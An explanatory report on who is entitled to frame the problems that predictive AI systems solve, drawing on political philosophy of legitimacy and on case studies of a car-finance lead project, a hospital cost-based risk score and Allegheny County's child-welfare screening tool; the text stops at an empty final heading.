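# Who Decides What Problem an AI System Solves, and How That Affects Trust in It

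## What it means to frame a problem, and who is entitled to do it

Governments and companies use AI systems to help decide who gets a loan, which benefit claims to investigate, and whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. Each system starts from somebody's idea of the problem. *Problem framing* means choosing a system's goal, what it predicts or does, whom it acts on, and whether to use an AI system at all. The *commissioning body*, the agency or company that asks for the system and will use it, makes some of these choices. Developers make others, and may not notice that they are doing so. The *decision subjects*, the people the system helps make decisions about, often have no part in these choices.

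Researchers in the 2010s showed that automated decisions often favoured some social groups over others, and a large literature on statistical tests of fairness followed. By the time anyone can test a model for fairness, someone has already decided what the model is for. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (Stone and Mittelstadt, 2024) argues that this literature mostly overlooked the earlier question of why the people who control such a system may hold that power at all.

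### From a slogan to a list of names

A hypothetical city wants "less welfare fraud". It pays benefits to 20,000 households, and its inspectors can visit 1,000 of them a year.

The slogan could mean recovering money, deterring false claims, or paying every household the right amount, which would make underpayments part of the problem too. An official in the benefits department chooses recovering money as the goal, because that is what the budget office asks about.

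A model also needs a *target variable*, a measurable quantity to predict. The city has no reliable record of fraud, since people hide it, but it does record which inspections ended in an order to repay, so the developer trains the model to predict repayment orders. The order is a rough *proxy*, something measurable that stands in for what the city wants to know. A family that misread a form and a family that hid a second income can both receive a repayment order, while a household that no inspector ever visited has none. If inspectors concentrated on one district for years, the model's predictions will tend to direct them back there.

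Somebody also chooses the remedy. A letter asking for a missing payslip is a minor inconvenience for a family, but a stopped payment may leave them unable to pay the rent. Simpler forms might prevent many of the honest mistakes without any model, and passing over that option is also part of the framing.

Suppose 400 of the 20,000 households are cheating, and the model picks 1,000 households for inspection, of which 200 are cheating. The other 800 are *false positives*, households it wrongly flags. If the official had chosen "the right amount" as the goal, the developer might have used the same files to look for families that the city underpays, and a false positive would have meant an unnecessary letter offering help. The code could be flawless in both versions, but the choice of goal changes who bears the consequences of the model's errors.

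Machine-learning researchers call the technical part of this work problem formulation. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) divides it into choosing the prediction target, the inputs and the range of cases to predict for. Its example is a bank that turns "creditworthiness" into the probability of a missed loan payment. Samir Passi and Solon Barocas spent six months observing a corporate data-science team. In *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (2019), they argue that a project's fairness often depends as much on how the team formulates the problem as on the finished model.

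The same discretion exists in careful academic work with no commercial client. *Toward a Taxonomy of Trust for Probabilistic Machine Learning* (Broderick, Gelman and colleagues, 2021) lists four steps at which trust in an analysis can break down. The first is the move from a real-world goal to a goal that the available data can serve, and the later ones are the mathematics, the algorithm and the code. The paper's example is a set of seven randomised trials of microcredit, small loans in developing countries, where the question was whether the loans were "beneficial". Researchers measured small-business profits in all seven trials, household consumption in only five, and outcomes like community health in fewer still. Someone also had to decide whether a goat in rural Mexico counts as consumption or as investment. The choice of summary matters too, because the average effect can be positive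 even if only a few borrowers gain and some lose. An economist who reports the average might therefore not answer the question about benefit that a village wanted answered.

*Report on the Designing Accountable Software Systems Workshop* (2026) records participants' warning that measurement choices can take policy questions out of democratic debate, because an algorithm's apparent objectivity hides the political judgement in it.

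### Legitimacy and the things people confuse with it

*Legitimacy* is entitlement to hold power over others. Stone and Mittelstadt define it more fully as a relation between decision-makers, who wield power through an automated system, and decision subjects. The relation specifies the conditions under which that power is morally permissible. They define power as the ability to make decisions unilaterally that affect other people's interests. Decision-makers include anyone whose choices about design, deployment or use substantively affect decision subjects, so the developer who picked repayment orders as the target needs an entitlement just as the inspector who reads the score does.

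Their main example is COMPAS, a risk-assessment tool that American courts have used in pretrial detention decisions. By building it, the company Northpointe acquired influence over detention that had previously belonged to the state. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2022) argues that people could once influence bail decisions in many jurisdictions at once only through legislatures and courts, but Northpointe's chief executive could do it by telling the engineers which understanding of fairness to adopt.

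Social scientists, following Max Weber, often treat an institution as legitimate to the extent that the public believes it is. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) uses the word this way because people cooperate with authorities they recognise, so a system that works well can still fail if the public rejects its makers' right to set its objectives. This report calls the public's belief that a power is rightly held *perceived legitimacy*, to distinguish it from whether the power is in fact rightly held. Such beliefs can be wrong, as Stone and Mittelstadt illustrate with Volkswagen, Wells Fargo and Enron, which all passed for upstanding companies until their misconduct came out. They expect more such errors with automated systems, because people stop questioning what they use every day, computation looks objective, and companies keep the workings secret. Stone and Mittelstadt still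 see a use for the public's beliefs, since campaigners against sweatshop labour put pressure on Nike and Apple by attacking their perceived legitimacy.

Fairness, accuracy and efficiency are a more tempting substitute, since they are real merits. Lazar's three questions about power help here. One can ask who holds a power, how they use it, and for what ends. Accuracy, efficiency and fairness all concern how someone uses a power, and the goal of the system belongs under "what ends". Stone and Mittelstadt reserve the word legitimacy for the answer to "who". (Lazar's own labels differ. He calls the right to hold a power "proper authority" and uses "procedural legitimacy" for the "how" question.)

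They use an everyday case to argue for keeping the questions separate. You are a superb investor, and a friend you care about squanders money. You would manage your friend's finances better than your friend does, but you have no right to take them over. Their harder case is the law against murder in apartheid South Africa. Preventing murder was reason enough to let the state enforce that law, even though the regime had no right to rule, and its rule remained a wrong that someone had to correct.

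Abiri gives a contemporary example of the same gap. Meta set up an Oversight Board, a court-like body that issues reasoned opinions on the company's content decisions. Such procedures can make moderation less arbitrary, but they do not justify Meta's power over public speech.

Some philosophers reject the separation and hold that a power is legitimate if it reaches the right ends better than any feasible alternative would. *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization* (Wielinga and Buijsman, 2024) describes a recent version by the philosopher Holm, for whom accuracy and fairness fully account for the legitimacy of an algorithm that helps with referral decisions. The example of the friend's finances does not quite refute this view, because your friend has an obvious prior claim to run their own affairs, whereas no single person has such a claim to a city's benefits budget, and somebody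 must run it. But the example does show that competence alone does not determine who should hold the power, and that is enough for the question of framing. Two equally able teams could frame the city's fraud problem in incompatible ways, and their skill would not settle whose framing should bind the claimants.

### Three ways to earn the entitlement

Stone and Mittelstadt examine three ways that political philosophers have proposed to justify the state's power. They doubt that any one of them fits every AI system, and say that many systems need no new justification. For example, an insurer that sets premiums under existing law already has the power to do so.

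Consent is the most familiar way to justify power over people. If people agree to a power over them, it becomes an extension of their own freedom. Valid consent has to be informed and voluntary, and consent to automated systems is often neither. People often don't know that a system is in use, so they cannot consent to it. Even with full disclosure, some of them could not or would not follow how a complex model works. Refusing is often unrealistic too. A defendant cannot choose another court, and the nearest school without algorithmic admissions may be two hours away. Poorer people have fewer alternatives, so relying on consent would leave them the most exposed to unjustified power. Stone and Mittelstadt conclude that consent can work where the stakes are low and people can reasonably walk away.

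*Public reason*, an idea from John Rawls, requires less than actual agreement. Power is legitimate if it follows a constitution whose essentials no reasonable person would reject, and its holders must defend those essentials with reasons that people of different religions and philosophies can share, such as equal basic rights. The philosopher Reuben Binns has proposed extending this test to algorithmic decisions, but shared reasons often can't settle more specific questions. If a tool that predicts reoffending is tuned to avoid false positives, fewer harmless people stay in jail but more future offenders go free. Tuning it to catch more offenders does the reverse. Reasonable people weigh jail's effect on jobs and families against the safety of neighbours and reach different conclusions. Rawls meant the test for the basic structure of society. Stone and Mittelstadt allow two exceptions, for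 systems that have become part of that structure and for groups whose members already agree on a lot, such as professions.

Stone and Mittelstadt are more hopeful about *democratic authorisation*. On this view, power is objectionable because it makes some people the superiors of others, and the remedy is to give each person equal influence over collective decisions. This works even when disagreement never ends, which is its great advantage over public reason. Elected representatives can supply this authorisation if voters choose them in fair elections, know what they plan to do, and can contest what they did. Real democracies fall short because money and education buy influence, so Stone and Mittelstadt treat legitimacy as a matter of degree: an imperfect process can still confer some, unless it is too unequal.

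Most voters cannot judge a machine-learning model, and Stone and Mittelstadt address this problem with an analogy to insurance. Parliament and regulators forbid discrimination and decide who may sell insurance, and insurers then set individual premiums within those limits. Legislatures could likewise set guidelines for automated systems and leave the technical decisions to experts. The analogy is sound for much of the engineering but weakest where the problem is framed. Choosing repayment orders as the target looks like a technical decision, so this division of labour would leave it to experts, although it largely settles whom the city will suspect. A general authorisation to use AI against fraud does not cover that choice.

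### Does AI create a new need for legitimacy?

In *Against "Democratizing AI"*, the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich (2022) opposes calls for broader and deeper public participation in AI governance. One of his objections is that there is no demand for legitimacy for such participation to meet. According to Wielinga and Buijsman, he reasons that AI never has a pervasive impact by itself, because it is always used within an institution that already holds the relevant powers. For example, a benefits office could investigate people before it bought software. If its authority was legitimate then, by this reasoning the software has not created a gap in legitimacy.

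Stone and Mittelstadt reply that a new relation of power needs justification whether or not it brings more coercion or wider reach, the changes Himmelreich looks for. A new relation arises whenever the parties or the kind of power changes. Both changed with COMPAS, since a private company entered the relation and judges began to rely on scores whose basis was opaque. Wielinga and Buijsman instead challenge Himmelreich's premise, arguing that no earlier institution held the power of social networks and search engines, which have their vast reach only because of their algorithms. They also cite research on Dutch municipalities where civil servants used their own discretion to develop systems that no elected body had chosen as policy.

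The reply refutes the general claim that AI never raises the question. But Stone and Mittelstadt do not say how large a change in procedure must be before a "new relation" exists, and offices change their procedures all the time. If the city's council had already approved ordering inspections by expected repayment, and the model only sorts the same queue faster, Himmelreich seems to be right about that city. He and his critics are closer on remedies than the dispute suggests. He wants to improve the democratic quality of administration, and they endorse his suggestion to work through existing legislatures and regulators. The wider debate continues in *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, where Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) list eight sceptical arguments that they consider misconceptions.

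### From entitlement to trust

*Trust* is a person's willingness to depend on a system or institution despite being vulnerable to it. *Trustworthiness* is whatever makes that trust justified, whether or not anyone feels it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on trust describes trust as an attitude and trustworthiness as a property. In the Holberg Prize's interview *What ought we do?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill calls trustworthiness the more important of the two. She says the difficulty is matching them, so that people trust the trustworthy and mistrust the rest. By her standard, a campaign that raises confidence in a bad system makes things worse. Whether better procedures raise trust in practice is a separate, empirical question.

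Lazar and Stone and Mittelstadt write about when power is permissible. Getting from there to trust takes a few more steps:

1. A framing decides who bears a system's errors. In the invented city, 800 innocent households bear them.
2. Those people can seldom change the framing or escape it. Whoever sets it therefore holds power over them.
3. Holding power over free and equal people requires an entitlement, and good results do not supply one.
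4. An entitled person can still choose badly or stray from what others authorised. People exposed to the errors can reasonably depend on that person only under *external accountability*, a duty to justify decisions to an outside body that can block, change or punish them.
5. So the people subject to a framing have reason to trust it only if someone entitled to set it did so and remains answerable for it.

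The conclusion states a necessary condition. An authorised system with a dreadful error rate deserves no trust either.

Lazar's argument connects the third and fourth steps. In his example, the residents of a town appoint 100 litter constables. A computer picks them at random and notifies them in secret, and nobody keeps a record. The next day, a constable orders you to pick up some litter but cannot show you any authority to do so. Lazar thinks the constable has none, because the town tried to grant it and failed. People who authorise a power must be able to find out who holds it and whether the holder keeps to the limits. For Lazar, it is enough that a reasonably competent member of the community could check; every decision need not be explained to every citizen. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) adds the condition that the chain of authorisation must end in a human decision-maker.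 If the chain for the city's target variable ends at a default setting in a software package, nobody has authorised it.

People rely on lifts without asking who was entitled to design them, because everyone agrees on what a working lift does. In such cases, a good record is enough for trust. A fraud model's record is harder to rely on because it is measured against a target chosen by the person who framed the problem. A city can report that 90 percent of the model's predictions of repayment orders came true without telling a claimant how many of the households ordered to repay had cheated. An outside auditor using a different measure could give some support for trusting the model, even if the question of who was entitled to frame the problem remained unsettled. The argument that trust depends on this entitlement is strongest where people disagree about what counts as success.

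### What can be wrong with a framing

Three defects deserve separate names, because a remedy for one does little for the others.

Someone may frame a problem without the authority to do so. For example, a product manager at a council's vendor might decide which claimants count as suspicious, although neither the council nor any law gave the manager the power to do so. The decision may be sensible, but it still needs authorisation, which the council can grant or refuse after reviewing the choice.

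A problem framing may have a wrongful aim even when the body that chose it had the authority to do so. Suppose a town council follows proper procedure and votes for a model that finds benefit claimants of one religion so that inspectors can harass them until they leave town. Wielinga and Buijsman make the general point that a system ordered by an elected government can still oppress the groups it targets. More voting does not fix this, and the right response is to drop the aim. Sometimes a wrongful aim also removes the authority, because people often grant powers only for proper purposes, and an official who goes beyond those purposes has no right to act.

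The target may be something nobody can measure. Suppose an elected council with decent motives asks for a score of each claimant's honesty. There is no record of honesty to train a model on, and every available proxy, such as late forms or past repayment orders, measures something else. The council must change the question or do without the model.

Controversy is distinct from all of these defects. A framing is *contested* when people with a stake in the goal or the categories dispute them, and *illegitimate* when someone not entitled to set it has set it. Suppose the city council holds public hearings, votes for the fraud model, publishes its target and submits to court review, but a claimants' union still objects. The framing is then contested but, on the democratic account, legitimate. The union may be asking for a higher threshold before an inspector calls, which is a request about design.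 Or it may hold that the city should not score poor households at all, which is an *objection to the premise* that a better threshold would not answer.

The reverse case attracts less attention. A software company ships a system for managing benefits with fraud scoring switched on and the target already chosen. No official reviews the setting, claimants never learn that it exists, and nobody complains for years.

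## How developers choose what to predict: a car-finance project and a hospital risk score

Unreviewed settings like that one usually start with a project team that needs to get a model working. The team picks a target, finds that its data won't support it and picks another, and nobody involved thinks of this as deciding whose interests count. Two well-known studies show how this happens. One uses fieldwork from 2017 and the other uses patient records from 2013 to 2015, but later research suggests that teams still choose targets this way.

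### The car-finance project

For *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, Passi and Barocas observed a team at a large American e-commerce and media company. One of them joined the team as a data scientist, conducted more than 50 interviews and took over 400 pages of notes. The project they describe belonged to a subsidiary they call CarCorp, which collects the details of people who want to buy a car but have poor credit or little credit history, and sells these "leads" to car dealers. CarCorp's project manager wanted to improve the quality of the leads so that dealers would keep paying for them.

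Nobody had a settled definition of lead quality. Some staff judged a lead by the person's salary, others by whether the dealer had the right car in stock. They agreed that a good lead brought the dealer business, so it had to be a person whose purchase the dealer could finance. Because dealers have different rules for approving loans, the first version of the problem was to match each person with the dealer most likely to approve their loan.

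A model can learn which leads dealers will approve only from records of past approvals. CarCorp had processed nearly two million leads in 2017, but few dealers told it which ones they had approved, because they gained little by doing so. The data scientists said the matching problem was impossible to solve without those records and told the business team to start collecting them.

Meanwhile, the two teams looked for something they could predict with the data they already had. Dealers rely heavily on credit scores in their decisions. US law bars CarCorp from getting a person's exact score from a credit bureau without consent, but other firms had supplied approximate score ranges for about a tenth of the leads. These ranges had improved the analysts' predictions of who could get finance, so the business team asked whether machine learning could predict the range for the remaining leads.

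The ranges differed between firms, so one might use 476–525 and another 451–500. A data scientist was trying to reconcile them when the business analysts offered a shortcut. According to market research and industry wisdom, a score above 500 greatly improved a person's chances, so the model only had to sort people into two groups, above 500 and below. But many people were in the 476–525 range, which includes scores on both sides of 500, and the models did little better than chance for them. Free tax data by zip code did not help. The team considered buying data from the credit bureau Experian, but decided against it because they could not tell whether it would help until they had bought it. Two months later the company halted the project.

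By then, the definition of "quality" had changed to approval by a particular dealer, and then to a credit score above 500. Passi and Barocas call this a chain of proxies. Each proxy was chosen for a practical reason, and most of the reasons concerned what data dealers would share, what the law allowed, and what Experian charged. But CarCorp had decided at the outset that quality meant what dealers wanted, because it needed to keep them as customers.

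The switch mattered to the people looking for a loan. Under the matching version, nearly everyone had some chance of reaching a dealer. Under the 500 threshold, people below the line might never reach one, even if dealers had financed others like them before. But a model that matches people to dealers also copies the dealers' past preferences, including their prejudices, and a threshold might bring dealers customers they would otherwise have passed over. The better choice depends on whether one cares more about getting people loans or about correcting dealers' biases. The team never explicitly debated it. Everyone in the discussions that Passi and Barocas recount worked for CarCorp or its parent: project managers, business analysts, data scientists and the director of data science. When an analyst later explained why the project had failed, he referred to the new target rather than the original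 goal, and talked about how hard it is to tell one low credit score from another.

### The hospital risk score

CarCorp abandoned the project before its model could affect anyone. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied a commercial model that American health systems were already using on millions of patients.

The model helped choose patients for care-management programmes, which give people with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. These programmes are expensive, so health systems want to enrol the patients who will benefit most. Identifying them would require estimating how each patient would fare with and without the programme. Health systems instead assumed that the patients with the greatest needs would benefit most. The manufacturer used medical costs as a measurable proxy for need, and trained the model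 to predict each patient's total costs in the following year.

Predicting cost was a defensible choice because insurers record it carefully, sick people usually cost more to treat, and the programmes existed partly to save money. It was also standard practice. The Society of Actuaries had judged the ten most widely used tools by how well they predicted cost.

Obermeyer and colleagues linked the risk scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital to their diagnoses, laboratory results and insurance claims. The hospital automatically put forward patients who scored above the 97th percentile and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. At the 97th percentile, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8. Black patients also had worse diabetes, blood pressure and kidney function than white patients with the same score. The researchers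 then simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the two groups were equally ill near the cut-off. In this simulation, the Black share of automatically selected patients rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

The model did not use race as an input, and it predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. At the median score, care went on to cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. But care for Black patients cost an average of $1,801 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several explanations, including difficulty getting to a clinic or taking time off work, discrimination by doctors, and distrust of the health system.

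Two invented patients show how the score separates people who are equally ill. Carol and Ruth both have diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney disease and heart failure, to the same degree. Carol lives near her clinic and has paid sick leave, so she keeps her appointments, and her care cost $14,000 last year. Ruth loses a day's wages with every visit, so she often cancels, and her care cost $8,000. The model, trained on thousands of similar records, predicts $15,000 for Carol next year and $9,000 for Ruth. If the cut-off is $12,000, only Carol gets a nurse. If their bills then come to exactly $15,000 and $9,000, anyone who checks the model against the costs it was built to predict will find no error.

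If the model predicted illness instead, Carol and Ruth should score about the same, provided that doctors have diagnosed all of Ruth's illnesses. A patient who misses appointments may have some that are undiagnosed. A count of recorded illnesses therefore reflects need more closely than spending does, but it still depends partly on access to care.

To see how much the target mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the same hospital's data, changing only what each one predicted. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

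| What the model predicted | Their share of all costs | Their share of all active chronic illnesses | Black patients among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The model trained on illness was somewhat worse at finding expensive patients and better at finding sick ones, and it nearly doubled the Black share of the group. A developer could have defended any of the three models as reasonable. Doctors did little to offset the effect of the target. Black patients made up 19.2 percent of those enrolled, compared with 18.3 percent in a simulation that filled the same places at random within each score band. Choosing the patients with the most predicted illnesses would have raised the figure to 29.2 percent.

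The researchers contacted the manufacturer only after finishing their analysis. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed the result. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than white patients with the same scores. Together they then tried a new target, an index that combined predicted health with predicted cost, and left the rest of the model unchanged. The excess fell by 84 percent, to 7,758. This was a trial on the manufacturer's data, and the researchers and the manufacturer were still working on a version for release when the paper appeared.

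### How developers choose and check targets now

Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement as Bricolage*, interviewed fifteen data scientists in healthcare and education in late 2023. Most were still making do with whatever data they had. One had set out to predict the complications of diabetes, found heart disease too hard to predict and switched to kidney function, much as CarCorp had switched to credit scores. (The aim was to demonstrate a new method, and this interviewee would have been stricter about a model for clinical use.)

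The interviewees cared whether a target measured the right thing but were flexible about it, while several had hard cut-offs for accuracy. One used a minimum of 0.7 on a common scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Guerdan and colleagues think developers set cut-offs for accuracy because it fits in a single number, while judging a target takes several kinds of evidence. One exception was a model that predicted the results of coeliac disease tests quite well. The interviewee realised that doctors had only tested patients who already looked ill, but the clinic wanted to screen everybody. The team found no way around this and dropped the project. The researchers recruited all fifteen interviewees through their own professional networks, so the interviews show that the old habit persists but not how common it is.

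*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) offers developers a better check, a statistical test of whether a model is predicting something it should not. The developer names some acceptable measures of the goal and one unacceptable measure, such as race. The developer then rescales the model's scores separately for each measure, to make the comparison fair, and compares the errors. The model passes only if it predicts the acceptable measures clearly better than the unacceptable one.

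Coston tried this test on a model that predicts law students' first-year grades from their admission-test scores and college grades. The model passed for gender but failed for race, even after retraining with a technique meant to remove racial information. A failed test can mean there is too little data, and 93 percent of the people in this dataset were white. But if a model keeps failing on plenty of data, Coston wants its developers to reconsider whether they chose the right target, or whether they should be predicting anything at all.

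A hospital could run the test with illness as the acceptable measure and high spending as the unacceptable one. But someone would first have to decide that spending was the wrong thing to predict, and in 2013 the industry believed in predicting it.

An auditor also has to compare the scores with some measure of need. *RISED* (2026), a framework for evaluating medical AI before use, sets three conditions for that measure. It must not derive from the model's target or the data behind that target, it must come from outside the data used to build the model, and a clinician must be able to defend it as a measure of need rather than of how much care people use. These conditions would have ruled out checking the hospital score against spending. But under *RISED* the fairness result never blocks deployment, and if no available measure qualifies, the result counts only as information. A hospital could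 therefore pass every binding check without knowing whether its score tracks need.

Other researchers have tried to improve how developers choose what to predict. *Tempo* (2025) presents software that lets data scientists and experts in the field define a prediction task together, with case studies that include critical care and readmissions from home care. Its developers found that involving experts earlier can reveal sooner that a goal is unworkable, which might have saved CarCorp some time. These experts are the professionals who make the decisions, so a patient like Ruth would still depend on one of them to think of her.

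US hospitals are about to lose a source of information about the models they buy. Since January 2025, certified health-record software that includes a predictive tool has had to come with 31 facts about the tool, such as who paid for it, what it is for, what data it learned from and how well it performs. *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), a rule from the federal office for health information technology (ONC), ends this requirement on 28 December 2026. ONC first proposed scrapping 34 of the 60 criteria for certifying such software and eventually scrapped 14, but it still removed the AI disclosures.

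According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the disclosures and that the cost of compliance discouraged investment. A large majority of public commenters opposed the removal, and some replied that the real readers were the hospital staff who buy and vet software. That seems right, since a purchasing committee can question a model's target in a way that a doctor on a night shift can't. The committee can still demand the same facts in its contract, but only if it knows to ask for them.

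### When a better target is enough

A new target could fix the hospital score because the researchers and the manufacturer agreed on its purpose, which was to direct extra nursing to the patients who needed it most. Given that purpose, evidence could show that cost was a poor target. The fix still depended on the manufacturer's goodwill, and Obermeyer and colleagues concede that other developers might respond differently. The agreement was also fragile because the programmes were partly meant to save money. An insurer that cared only about savings could have kept the original target, and no finding about Ruth's illnesses would have proved it wrong.

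Passi and Barocas cite a practice whose aim people do dispute. Some American universities predict how large a discount each applicant needs to enrol. Instead of spending $20,000 to cover one poor student's tuition, a university can offer $5,000 each to four richer applicants, who pay the rest, and collect an extra $240,000 over four years. A more accurate model of who will accept the offer would make the scheme more profitable, but it would not satisfy a critic who thinks the money should have gone to the poor student.

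## Child-welfare risk scores in Allegheny County: officials and experts set the question

Since 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has used a predictive model to help choose which families to investigate for child abuse and neglect. Officials and the researchers they hired decided what the model predicts. Hardly anyone there objects to the aim of protecting children, but people disagree about which families the county should suspect, what evidence it should use, and whether a struggling family needs an investigator or some other kind of help.

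### How the county came to score families

When someone phones the county's hotline about a family, a call screener and a supervisor decide whether to send an investigator. State law requires them to investigate reports of physical or sexual abuse, but they may dismiss reports of neglect, truancy or a parent's drug use. The county received 11,751 of these discretionary reports in 2017.

Screeners could look up a family's history in the county's data warehouse, which links records from many public agencies. They struggled to make sense of all the records, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019). Researchers who scored old reports with the new model found that the county had investigated 48 percent of the reports rated lowest-risk and dismissed a quarter of those rated highest-risk. Among children in the investigated families, half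 of those rated highest-risk went into foster care within two years, compared with one percent of those rated lowest-risk.

In 2014 the department invited proposals for "decision-support tools and predictive analytics", so prediction was part of the brief before any bidder had studied the problem. It received 15 proposals and chose a team led by Rhema Vaithianathan of Auckland University of Technology. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool went live in August 2016.

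The first version used more than 100 facts about each child from 21 sources, including child-protection files, jail bookings, public benefits, and publicly funded mental-health and addiction treatment. It produced scores from 1 to 20, and the screener saw the highest score of any child in the household, even if the caller had not named that child as a victim. One model predicted whether a judge would remove the child from home within two years if the county investigated. Another predicted whether someone would report the child again if the county did not investigate. The department dropped the second target in late 2018 because a repeat report is weak evidence of serious abuse and because racial disparities are widest at the reporting stage.

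A research review by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) explains the tool's later rules. If the score is 18 or more and a child under 16 lives in the household, the software selects an investigation by default and shows the screener a "high-risk protocol" label instead of the number. If the score is 12 or less and every child is at least seven, it selects dismissal. Supervisors can override either default. In the tool's first full year, they investigated only 63 percent of the reports it marked for "mandatory" investigation. The investigators who visit a family never see the score.

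The tool appears to be still in use in 2026, since the Allegheny County Department of Human Services describes it in the present tense on its web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*. The page says that the score estimates a child's likelihood of "experiencing harm" within two years, but the model predicts whether a judge will remove the child from home. The team at CarCorp ended up talking about the proxy and forgetting the goal. The department has instead given the proxy the name of the goal, which makes it harder for a parent to notice the difference.

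### Who attended the meetings

The department says it held three early meetings about the project for "key external stakeholders and funders" and then three open community meetings, to which it invited more than 30 groups, including the courts and the American Civil Liberties Union. Local advocates were mostly pleased. Scott Hollander, who runs KidsVoice, an organisation that speaks for children in the child-welfare system, told the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2017) that he had been to several meetings and thought people took the comments seriously.

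The county also hired a consultancy, Hornby Zeller Associates, to study the launch. Its report, *Allegheny County Predictive Risk Modeling Tool Implementation* (2018), lists advocacy groups, service providers, court staff and "consumer groups" among the attendees at the community meetings. After the launch, the consultants interviewed a dozen people. At least half were county staff, and the rest came from service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and the family court. The judge they interviewed said she couldn't examine the algorithm but had confidence in the people who presented it.

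Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, studied eight official documents about the tool, from the 2014 call for proposals to the 2024 review. They found no affected family among the participants in any of them. Families appear only as people whose data the model uses. (Their wider theory is that agencies record the kinds of public input that leave their power alone.)

That finding needs a small qualification, because "consumers" often means people who use social services. Some parents may therefore have attended, although the consultants do not report what any parent said. Pandey and Saxena also write that the official record contains no challenge to treating poverty as a risk. Hornby Zeller Associates did record a related worry, that the tool might preserve or worsen racial or socioeconomic disparities. The presenters replied that the tool should make decisions more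 consistent and leave less room for screeners' implicit biases. The county then looked into race and left it out after finding that using it as an input barely improved accuracy, but the consultants describe no similar inquiry into poverty.

The department seems to have approached a later project differently. Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2020) says it involved families, among others, in designing Hello Baby, a programme meant to reach families before a crisis.

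### The argument from accuracy

Before the launch, the county asked the philosopher Tim Dare and Eileen Gambrill, a professor of child and family studies, to review the planned tool. In *Ethical Analysis*, Dare and Gambrill (2017) judged it ethically appropriate. Their main argument compares the tool with what the county would do otherwise. Screeners have to decide every day which families to investigate, and however they decide, they will sometimes stigmatise a family with a false positive or leave a child in danger by missing a case. A more accurate tool makes fewer mistakes of both kinds, so the reviewers thought it was ethically problematic not to use the most accurate one, and found it hard to imagine an argument against using it.

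They approved the tool on the condition that the county train its staff, monitor the tool, respond to high scores with help rather than punishment, and pay for services that work. The county also could not treat the tool as a chance to cut spending on child protection.

On consent, Dare and Gambrill argued that a hotline call gives the county some reason to look into a family, which it would lack if it scored every child at birth. They added that the tool may only be a better way of doing what screeners were already allowed to do. Himmelreich makes the same argument about AI in general. Dare and Gambrill recognized that this argument depends on whether a diligent screener could have found the same information. Some screeners told Hornby Zeller Associates that they had searched the data warehouse for fewer than half of their reports. The department now requires screeners to run the tool before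 they finalize any decision. In its *Response to Ethical Analysis* (2017), the Allegheny County Department of Human Services concluded that consent and privacy were not relevant concerns, since the county already owned the data and the same staff would use it.

The comparison shows that a county without a model also makes errors. But the reviewers accepted the targets that the county and its researchers had chosen. As with the hospital score, a model can predict its target well and still miss the people it is meant to find, in this case endangered children. One county staff member told the consultants that screeners use "risk" to mean an imminent danger of serious harm, whereas the tool's "risk" was the chance of a later report or foster care. Grading screeners on how well they predict foster care therefore tests them on a task they weren't trying to do.

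### Whether records of poverty are evidence of danger

Dare and Gambrill came closest to the question of poverty when they discussed race. Black children in the county were almost three times as likely as white children to have contact with the child-welfare system. They wrote that this gap might be no cause for concern if it reflects a real difference in need for protection, perhaps because race tracks economic disadvantage. They did not ask whether economic disadvantage itself should count towards a family's score.

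There are two reasons to doubt that it should. One is that poor families leave more government records. The data for the first version included mothers who had drug treatment at publicly funded clinics, but might have missed those who paid private clinics for the same treatment. Chouldechova, Benavides-Prado and colleagues (2018), who worked on the tool, acknowledge in *A case study of algorithm-assisted decision making* that relying on government records may put poor communities at a disadvantage.

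The other concerns the target, which is a child's removal from home. Suppose a judge removes a child from a flat without heating, when a month's rent would have let the family move somewhere warm. A model trained on such cases learns, correctly, that signs of poverty predict removal. Its accuracy then partly reflects how the courts and the county have treated poor families, and a more accurate model would only reproduce that treatment more closely.

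The county has answers to both. Judges decide on removals, and parents, children and the county all have lawyers, so the department's FAQ describes removal as "reasonably independent" of the child-welfare agency. For 45 percent of families, receiving public benefits was associated with a lower score than similar families had. The department dropped benefits data and most mental-health and addiction records from the second version of the model, but it did so because the data had changed since the researchers built it. The second version still used jail, juvenile-probation and child-welfare records.

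The county's best evidence that the score tracks harm to children comes from hospitals, which record injuries independently of the county's screeners. Among children with the highest placement score, 0.65 percent had a hospital visit for self-inflicted injury or suicide, compared with 0.03 percent of those with the lowest. Scores from the second version also rose with the rate of abusive injuries. This evidence does not separate the contribution of poverty-related records from that of everything else in the model, or settle who should respond. The department noticed that many high-scoring children were older, and that screeners did not think the reports about them described abuse or neglect. It wondered whether to direct these young people to other services instead. That would change the remedy but keep the prediction, so the score's accuracy is not an argument against it.

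### What the evaluations found

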